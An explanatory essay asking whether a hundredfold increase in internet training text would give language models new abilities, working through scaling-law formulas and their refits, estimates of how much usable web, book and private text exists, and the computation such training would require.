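# Would more internet text make language models qualitatively better?

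## What is the argument that more text would bring only more of the same?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text that people have written, much of it from the web. For years developers improved models by making them larger and training them on more of this text. The web is finite, though, and people often estimate that the unused text is only about a hundred times what developers have used so far. Researchers disagree about whether an increase of that size would give models new kinds of ability or only make them a little better at what they already do.

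### How a language model learns from text

Before pretraining, a program cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program checks which token came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training can change, to make that token slightly more probable in that context. A model's size is its number of parameters. The program repeats this process for billions or trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label the text. The result is a base model. Developers then put it through post-training, which ranges from training on instructions to reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

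Learning to predict the next word can teach a model more than word order. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced a model called GPT-2, gives the usual explanation, which is that varied web text contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". For example, a news story may quote a French minister and then give the English translation, and a model that has learned some translation will predict the English better.

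Developers measure a language model's success by its loss, in units called nats. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30. Many researchers prefer to quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 2 and 10 in these cases. Perplexity is equivalent to the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test set of older text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and its successor GPT-3 had 20.5.

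From 2020 on, researchers found that simple formulas, known as scaling laws, predict the loss well. The blogger dynomight explains the best-known one, published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, in *First principles on AI scaling*. It adds up three amounts: an error from having too few parameters, an error from having too little text, and a floor of 1.69 that remains however much of either is added, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. When dynomight put the published figures for GPT-3 and two other large models of the time, Gopher and PaLM, into the formula, lack of text accounted for over 80% of the avoidable error in each. By the same formula, a model trained on GPT-3's text could not have matched PaLM with any amount of computation. Developers therefore had good reason to look for more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and four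 years later Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, fifty times as many.

### The argument in four premises

Put as a list, the argument that this growth is running out of rewards goes like this:

1. Developers have already used the text that is easy to gather.
2. What remains is at most about a hundred times as much, or two orders of magnitude.
3. Each further tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by less than the one before.
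4. The added text resembles the text that models have already learned from.

Therefore more text would improve models in degree and not in kind.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made much of this argument in a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They wrote that companies were already using all the readily available sources, and that scaling might have "a couple of orders of magnitude" left or might already be over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view of the supply in a December 2024 talk. In Timothy B. Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Dean Ball summarized the talk as claiming that pretraining is ending because internet text has run out. Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, corrected him, saying that Sutskever had spoken of the end of pretraining as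 we know it, which is a weaker claim.

The shrinking returns follow from the shape of the scaling laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published results and finds that in nearly all of them the loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of about −0.05. A tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about 11% of the loss. Three such increases would lower a loss of 2.00 to 1.78, then 1.59, then 1.42. The drops shrink from 0.22 to 0.19 to 0.17, though each takes ten times as much computation as the last. The added computation is used for a larger model as well as for more text, so these figures do not give the return on text alone.

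Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, more text will eventually stop helping, because the data will already include every task that text will ever contain. They say the evidence is incomplete on whether models are this limited, but they lean towards thinking that models are.

A small fall in loss means a small change in ability only if the two move together, and none of the premises establishes that they do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves insist that they don't, because scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, and no law governs which abilities appear. They use this point against people who expect new abilities to keep appearing, but it applies equally to people who are confident that new abilities will stop. The shrinking returns therefore support the conclusion less than they seem to, and the argument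 depends more on the claim about resemblance.

More text of the same kind might still teach a model something new, because a task can be present in the training text without the model having learned it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported that GPT-2 "still underfits WebText", its training set, which means that the text held regularities the model had not yet learned. More text would also add material on rare subjects. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's text to leave only English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) notes that the model could still translate a little between the two languages. A hundred times more text of the same mixture would turn 10 megabytes on an obscure subject into a gigabyte, which might make a large difference for that subject even though the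 collection as a whole would resemble the old one.

### The case for new abilities

Those who disagree point out that earlier increases in scale brought abilities that nobody had trained for or predicted from the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in late 2026. He reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means that GPT-4 gave the correct token a probability about 8% higher on average. (OpenAI measures these losses on its own computer code, so they are not comparable with the floor of 1.69.) But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10%. Pachocki adds that a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics,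 and that it was not at all clear in advance that abilities would arrive at those losses.

A model's average loss may barely change when the model suddenly improves at one skill, because few tokens may depend on that skill. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from hopeless to nearly perfect on those tokens, with its loss on them falling from 3 nats to 0.1. The overall loss falls by about 0.0003 nats, too little to notice.

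Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presents the dispute as a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Believer argues that a model can predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* only if it grasps the gene-centred view of evolution, so better prediction has to come from better understanding. The Skeptic replies that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need some 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. By Pachocki's account, OpenAI's models were resolving open mathematical questions within three years of the essay, though nobody had found that much more text. The Skeptic was therefore wrong about the requirement, but this is a problem for the Believer too, because it suggests that the improvement came from something other than vastly more human writing.

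Pachocki's evidence has a similar weakness. He attributes the steep recent fall in the loss of OpenAI's models mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and he does not single out extra text, so loss can fall for other reasons. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts that lower loss and better mathematics arrived together but asks how much of this is just everything improving over time. On the same graph, GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. thezvi credits post-training for nearly all of that progress, which suggests that models can gain new abilities without much change in loss.

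The argument from shrinking returns has failed once before. In 2020, another group of researchers noted that doubling model size had recently brought a gain of only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a reading test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its prompt included worked examples. The examples helped by showing that the answer had to be a single word, but only the larger models could make good use of them.

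### Three meanings of "qualitative"

People who disagree about whether a change is qualitative often have different changes in mind. A model may begin to succeed at a task it used to fail. It may gain a general skill, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt (the text a user supplies). Or it may become reliable enough for uses where it previously made too many mistakes.

Three-digit addition in GPT-3 improved qualitatively by some standards but not others. Brown and colleagues gave 2,000 such problems to models of several sizes, with examples in the prompt. The model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% right, while the full model, with 175 billion, got 80.2%. Memory of the training text does not explain this, because only 17 of the 2,000 problems turned up there. If the standard is failure turning into success, the change is plainly qualitative. But accuracy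 fell to about 25% with four digits and about 10% with five. A person who had learned to carry would have slowed down and made a few more mistakes, so it is hard to call this a general skill. An error rate of one in five on three-digit problems is also too high for accounting.

The distinction matters because small, steady gains can open up new uses. For example, suppose a job has a hundred steps and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of such jobs it completes successfully from about 37% to about 90%. Someone could therefore accept all four premises, agree that more text would bring only refinement, and still expect it to change what people can use models for.

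### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Both camps draw on the same short history, three models that OpenAI released between 2019 and 2023.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages | Coherent text over a page or more |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | Learning a task from examples in the prompt |
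| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | High marks in professional exams; useful step-by-step reasoning |

GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and about half of its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. It also had some ability to summarize, translate and answer questions about a passage, though it wasn't trained specifically for any of these tasks. GPT-3 wrote short news articles that people could tell from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When Brown and colleagues inserted stray punctuation into a word and asked for the original, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time after seeing examples, so it was learning something from the prompt. None of the models they tested could spell a word backwards. Learning from the prompt was GPT-3's headline skill, but GPT-2 had already shown a weak form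 of it, answering 4% of the questions in a set called Natural Questions. GPT-3 answered 15% without examples and 30% with them.

GPT-4 improved unevenly on its predecessor. Its scores rose sharply on the bar exam and in calculus but did not change in English literature or on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination. It still stated falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI found that the base model did as well as the finished one on the multiple-choice exams, so post-training does not explain those scores.

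It is impossible to isolate the effect of text from this history, because other things changed along with it. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The collection it drew on held about 500 billion tokens, while an expanded version of GPT-2's collection held 19 billion, so the available text grew at least 26-fold. Computation, which is roughly six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens, rose with both. The sources changed as well. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) points out that GPT-3 learned from webpages, Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2 from webpages only. Outsiders do not have the totals for GPT-4. Patel calls GPT-4 a hundredfold increase over GPT-3, without breaking that down into text and size.

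Some evidence favours model size over more text. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The leap in three-digit addition happened among these models, with no increase in text. The amount of text could still matter, since a model with 175 billion parameters might have learned no arithmetic from a tenth as much. The closest comparison in the other direction is Chinchilla, which DeepMind made much smaller than its earlier model Gopher and trained on far more text, using about the same computation. Chinchilla's avoidable error was much lower, by dynomight's estimate. However, that estimate is for the loss, and it doesn't establish whether a smaller model trained on more text gains abilities that a larger one lacks.

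## How much more text exists than models have already used?

The claim that at most a hundred times more text remains depends on how much text exists and how much of it models have already learned from. Outsiders have to estimate both. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the supply in detail in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They counted only text that people wrote.

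### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. Google does not publish the size of its index, so they inferred it from word frequencies. They measured how often each of 100 common and rare words occurs in a large sample of web text, then asked Google how many pages contain each. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, for example, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Each word gave a different total, and the median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate also depends on which of Google's counts are used. They used the counts that Google supplies to programmers, which are about twice those on its search page.

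To turn pages into tokens, they needed the length of an average page. They took it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on. Its average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The calculation is then:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page × ¼ token per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion), and comes from a simulation that varies all three quantities. Common Crawl has only about 75 billion distinct addresses, which gives 130 trillion tokens (100 to 260 trillion).

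Both figures leave out what search engines cannot reach, such as most of Facebook. To estimate the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues started from the number of people writing online instead of the number of pages. Using published statistics for the large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this down for earlier years according to how many people were online, and the years added up to 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. This total covers everything people have uploaded, so in principle it includes pages that have since disappeared.

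The size of the whole web is probably no better known than that of the indexed web, even though its interval is narrower. The estimate for the whole web assumes that the average person online has always written as much as in 2024, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that this is wrong. The count of the indexed web could also be too low if Common Crawl and Google favour English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while one observatory of online languages puts the English share of the web at around 20%. Correcting for that would raise the count by a factor of 2.25 at most.

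Waiting for people to write more would not help much. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish as fast as new ones appear, and Villalobos and colleagues assume growth of 0 to 10% a year. They also calculate that paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

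### How much of it is usable

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate and lists of links, and developers throw most of it away. No standard measure of text quality exists, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text other researchers had discarded to get the best models. In one experiment, models did best when trained on only 10% of the original crawl, and using the rest was no better than repeating that 10%. Another team got good results with much lighter filtering. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed. For the indexed web, that is about 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

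They then adjusted for repetition, since a model can learn from the same text several times, though it learns less each time. Experiments by other researchers suggested that repeating text could at best be as useful as having 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. With both adjustments, they estimated an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This is larger than the amount of usable text that exists, because it counts the same text more than once. For example, a fifth of the indexed web counted three times comes to about 300 trillion tokens.

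The forecast is based on this stock and the growth of training sets. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives about 330 trillion, so the forecast is that a single training run will use the whole stock in 2028. The 80% interval, which also allows for limits on computation, runs from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than is most efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, and this would use up the stock sooner. At five times the most efficient ratio of text to parameters, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025.

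The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had assumed that much of it had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources, but later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better. That finding raised their estimate fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. Forecasts of when text will run out depend heavily on what developers count as good text, which could change again.

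### How much text models have used

Training sets have kept growing since Llama 3. In 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page that collects developers' published figures.

Some counts from 2026 are higher than Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, but they include more than text. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. A copy of the model card for Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5* gives about 48 trillion, also including other media, while Xiaomi puts the Pro version at 27 trillion. The data company Kili Technology reports 32 trillion for DeepSeek V4, and the blog post *MAI-Thinking-1* gives 30 trillion for the Microsoft model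 of that name. Qwen3's total is therefore still a reasonable figure for the most text a developer is known to have used, though a few of these models may have exceeded it.

If the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would hold about 58 trillion in 2026. The largest disclosed sets are slightly smaller, even with images and sound included. They are a poor guide to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may have been trained on much more. Developers who release their models for others to run usually report at least the total size of their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 such releases and found that 37 met their standard for reporting the size of the training data, but only 3 met their standard for reporting what kinds of text it contained.

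A total of 36 trillion tokens may overstate how much distinct human writing a model was trained on, because developers repeat text and some of the text may come from other models. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on data that was 40% synthetic and 15% rewritten web pages. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same text can have different token counts. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model that is strong in Korean, gives a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with other common tokenizers.

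Duplicates probably matter most. In several widely used open collections, over half the documents have at least one copy, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). FineWeb, a set of filtered English pages from Common Crawl's archives since 2013, holds 15 trillion tokens. Removing every duplicate would leave only 3 or 4 trillion, according to the blog Educating Silicon, which published an inventory of the world's text in 2024. FineWeb's makers kept many duplicates because models trained without them did worse. Popular pages recur more often, so keeping duplicates gives those pages extra weight.

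English makes up a little under half of Common Crawl, so if good text is about as common in other languages, the whole archive would yield about 7 to 9 trillion tokens of it without duplicates. A developer who trains a model on 36 trillion tokens therefore almost certainly repeats much of the text, even after adding books, code and pages from private crawls.

### Is a hundred times more a fair figure?

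Comparing the estimates of supply with Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens gives very different answers, depending on which text one counts.

| Text | Tokens | Multiple of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 130 trillion | About 4 |
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | About 14 |
| Indexed web, usable part | 50–200 trillion | About 1.4 to 6 |
| Effective stock, with repetition | 300 trillion | About 8 |
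| Whole web, unfiltered | 3,100 trillion | About 86 |

Only the whole web (everything people have put online, including on closed platforms) has close to a hundred times as much text as Qwen3's training set. A hundred times that set would be 3,600 trillion tokens, which is more than the median estimate for the whole web, even before junk is removed. If 10% to 40% of the text were usable, as on the indexed web, the usable part would be 9 to 34 times the size of Qwen3's training set. Even that range may be too high, because Villalobos and colleagues think social media posts are probably of much lower quality than web pages.

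Narayanan and Kapoor's "couple of orders of magnitude" is therefore best taken as an upper bound. On the central estimates, the usable public text is less than ten times the size of the largest known training set. If Google's index is near the top of its range, at 2,100 trillion tokens, and 40% of it is usable, the usable text would be 23 times as large as that training set.

The comparison sets filtered text against Qwen3's count, which probably includes repeats and so makes the used text look larger than it is. A fairer comparison applies the same filter to both sides. If developers have already used everything worthwhile in Common Crawl, the indexed web, which is about four times as large, would offer about four times as much good text, however strict the filter. The whole web would offer about 24 times as much, provided that private messages and posts are as useful as web pages. The true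 multiples are probably lower, because this calculation leaves out the books, code and private crawls that developers have also used.

### Where the remaining text is

The inventory in Educating Silicon was put together source by source, so it gives a partial check on these totals.

 The author worked from published statistics where they existed and guessed where they did not.

| Source | Tokens | How firm the figure is |
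|---|---|---|
| Good public web text, all languages | 60–160 trillion | A guess, from "extremely crude reasoning" |
| Every distinct book | 21 trillion | Estimated number of titles, assumed average length |
| Academic articles | 1 trillion | Estimated number of papers, average length |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 trillion | Count from 2014, words per page from a quick sample |
| Public code | 0.8 trillion | Size of an existing collection |
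| Speech on YouTube | 7 trillion | Measured videos, guessed share with useful speech |
| Twitter and Weibo | 49 trillion | Company figures and studies of post length |
| Facebook posts | 140 trillion | Company figure from 2015, extended to 2024 |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | Guess that about three years of messages survive |
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | Guess that the average user keeps five years |

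The author estimates that public text totals at most 100 to 200 trillion tokens, about 3 to 6 times Qwen3's training set. This is close to the range for the usable indexed web, but the two estimates share some evidence, and the blog's figure for the largest public item is a guess. All existing text totals perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, about 56 times Qwen3's training set, and most of it is messages and email.

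**Web archives** keep past versions of pages and pages that no longer exist, but most of their content is repeated. Common Crawl has saved over 250 billion pages from only about 75 billion distinct addresses, so roughly 70% of its copies come from repeat visits to the same addresses. Deleted pages are a more promising source of new text. Studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. If the indexed web had held 510 trillion tokens throughout the past decade and lost text at those rates, between 100 and 800 trillion tokens would have disappeared. Archives must offer far less than that, because many broken links lead to pages that have only moved, archives missed many of the deleted pages, and most of what they saved would fail a quality filter.

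**Books and documents** add less text than one might expect. Google has scanned about 40 million books, or 4.8 trillion tokens by the blog's estimate. Anna's Archive, a large unauthorised online library, has about 3.9 trillion, with some overlap. All the books ever published would contain fewer tokens than Qwen3's training set. Academic articles are mostly PDFs, and many would need software to recognise the text in page images. Court records are public in the United States, but the federal system charges 10 cents a page, so a full copy would cost around a billion dollars. Germany has published about 50 billion tokens of court decisions, which may be only 1% of the total.

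**Transcribed video** would also add little text. A research project estimated that YouTube had 14.7 billion public videos in 2024, averaging about ten minutes each. The blog's author assumed that a quarter of them contain useful speech at 140 words a minute, which gives 5.2 trillion words, or 7 trillion tokens. TikTok would add about 5 trillion tokens, and podcasts, television and radio together about 1.4 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all online video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, but they count the pictures, at 30 tokens a second. Speech comes to at most 4 or 5 tokens a second.

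Estimates vary more widely for **social media**. For Facebook, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 100 trillion tokens, while the blog's estimate is 140 trillion. To estimate the total text on all closed platforms, they divided the amount of text on a single platform by that platform's share of web traffic. This gives 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook's figures and 140 trillion using Reddit's, which they included as a check. They settled on an average of 760 trillion, which they expect to be right only to within a factor of ten.

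**Messages and email** are the largest sources and the least certain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that instant messages contain over 1,000 trillion tokens, compared with the blog's 650 trillion. They seem to have converted words to tokens incorrectly, counting an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens when their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. Correcting this would raise their message estimate by more than half. For email, they estimate about 625 trillion tokens in a single year, while the blog's figures imply about 240 trillion. Most of the gap comes from different guesses about how many emails are neither spam nor copies.

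### What keeps text out of reach

Privacy rules out most of the largest sources. People did not write their emails and messages for companies to train models on, and a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training text. The blog's author considers this text "clearly off limits to responsible private actors", and Villalobos and colleagues expect anyone who tries to use it to face legal challenges. Meta reportedly used no user data for Llama 3, even though Mark Zuckerberg had boasted that its own collection was larger than Common Crawl.

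Competing companies also hold different parts of the private text. By the blog's estimate, Google has around 400 trillion tokens in Gmail, about 11 times Qwen3's training set, and Meta has the Facebook posts. Neither is likely to share its text with the other. A company that ignored privacy would therefore still have far less text than the whole web's total.

Much public text is under copyright, so developers who want to avoid legal disputes have little text to use. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026), in *Common Corpus*, assembled what they describe as the largest open training set of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed. It contains about 2 trillion tokens, one eighteenth of Qwen3's total. Most large developers evidently use far more, but they rarely say where it comes from. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists public sources, material acquired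 from third parties and synthetic data, without giving amounts. In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying documentation.

Some public pages are hard to collect. Common Crawl misses PDFs, pages behind a login and sites that assemble their text only when a visitor opens them. A richer organisation can overcome these technical obstacles, since Common Crawl had spent only about $4 million in 15 years at the time of the blog post. But site owners can also tell crawlers to stay away or block them, and then a developer needs permission to use the text even though anyone can read it.

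Newer crawls also contain more machine-written text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is between 9% and 25% of the amount Villalobos and colleagues estimate people uploaded that year. Much of it stayed in private conversations, but some ended up on public pages, where crawlers collect it. Their estimates exclude machine-written text, so a developer who crawls the web in 2026 could collect many more tokens than predicted without finding any more human writing.

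## How far would a hundred times more text lower prediction error?

If developers found a hundred times more text as good as what they already have, the loss would fall by between 0.02 and 0.05 nats per token under the scaling law published with Chinchilla, depending on whose estimates of the law's constants one uses. Training efficiently on that text would take about 100,000 times as much computation as Meta used for Llama 3.

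### The formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, chosen to match the measured losses as closely as possible.

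E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the error from limited model size, since even the best model with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor. B/D^β is the error from limited text, because the model learns from only a sample of the language and training adjusts it a limited number of times. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the text therefore reduces B/D^β by about 18% and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

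Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOP, so a larger model must train on less text. Advice from 2020 was to use a tenfold increase in computation for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio of text to size stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. In practice that ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

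### Working through the example

For Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the published constants give a text term of 410.7 / (36 trillion)^0.28, or 0.066 nats. With a hundred times more text, or 3,600 trillion tokens, the term falls to 0.018 nats. This lowers the loss by 0.048 nats, so the model gives the correct token about 5% more probability on average.

The published constants are slightly wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to spoil the fit. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and the original team confirmed this. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. It implies about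 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to new models trained on a different collection of text and got B = 16,597 and β = 0.435.

| Constants | Text term at 36 trillion tokens | At 3,600 trillion | Fall in loss |
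|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| The same, unrounded | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.018 |

The refit cuts the predicted gain by more than half because it attributes more of the loss to the floor and much less to the text term. Its steeper exponent only partly offsets this, with a hundredfold increase in text removing 81% of the text term, compared with 72% under the published constants. Qin and colleagues' result is close to the refit's, but the match may be partly luck, since their largest model had only 600 million parameters and their formula typically missed the measured losses by about 4%.

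Another hundredfold increase in text would lower prediction error much less than the last one did, on either set of constants. Going from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion, a factor of 120, lowered the text term by 0.185 nats on the published constants and 0.109 on the refitted ones. Another factor of 100 would lower it by about a quarter as much on the published constants and about a sixth as much on the refitted ones. If the usable supply is only about four times what developers have used, as the comparison of Common Crawl with the indexed web suggested, using all of it would lower the term by 0.021 nats on the published constants or 0.009 on the refitted ones.

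### How far the formula can be trusted

All these figures are extrapolations beyond the fitted range. Hoffmann's experiments used at most 500 billion tokens of text, so 36 trillion is 72 times the largest amount tested and 3,600 trillion is 7,200 times. Chinchilla provided one check at larger scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher.

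A formula can describe a set of training runs well and still predict larger runs badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of this on Hoffmann's data. The formula matched the data well when fitted to all of it. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less computation, its errors in predicting the rest grew as the gap in computation widened.

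One reason is that very different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those the usual method returns. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread arose because the usual method had missed the best fit, but a better search does not solve the problem. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit has a related weakness, because the standard error on its floor is 0.03 nats, larger than the entire fall of 0.019 nats that its constants predict.

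The formula may also have the wrong shape. It adds the size term to the text term, so extra text is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains added up. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

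L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. In the main fits, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new version was more accurate, especially for models trained on unusually large or small amounts of text for their size. On runs beyond the fitted range in both model size and amount of text, the new version reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's own set, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the other.

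With the constants fitted to Meta's own runs, Hoffmann's formula predicts that going from 36 trillion to 3,600 trillion tokens would lower the loss of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by about 0.03, while the version with k predicts about 0.11. With the constants fitted to the other set, adding k increases the predicted fall by only about half. The 0.11 figure may not be right, since on Hoffmann's original measurements k comes out close to 1 and the new formula does no better than the old one. Even an error of 0.70% amounts to 0.014 nats at a loss of 2, nearly as large as the entire gain that Besiroglu's constants predict.

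Videau and colleagues also found that the data do not determine the floor, E. On one set of runs, introducing k lowered the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03. They warn against concluding that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of their runs came near the point where the loss levels off, so a high floor fits the results as well as a low floor with slowly shrinking error. It is therefore unknown how much error more text could remove.

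Longer extrapolations can succeed under some conditions. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, which describes one of a family of models released in 2026, cites *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, a write-up by Will Held and the Marin Community. Extrapolating across a 300-fold increase in computation is a demanding test, but the hundredfold example requires a far larger increase.

### What it would cost

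At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens should have 1.8 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a hundred times more text, the model should also be a hundred times larger, with 180 trillion parameters. Training it would take 10,000 times the computation, about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Training Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026). The run on a hundred times more text would need 100,000 times as much computation. Leading companies often keep their totals secret and have probably gone well past Llama 3, but even a run with a hundred times Llama 3's computation would be a thousand times too small. If the computation in the largest runs grew fourfold every year, it would take more than eight years to grow by a factor of 100,000.

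The best ratio of tokens to parameters may not stay at 20. Videau and colleagues found that it falls as computation grows in one set of their runs and rises in the other. If it rose to 200, the model could be a tenth of the size and the training computation would drop to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still 10,000 times Llama 3's.

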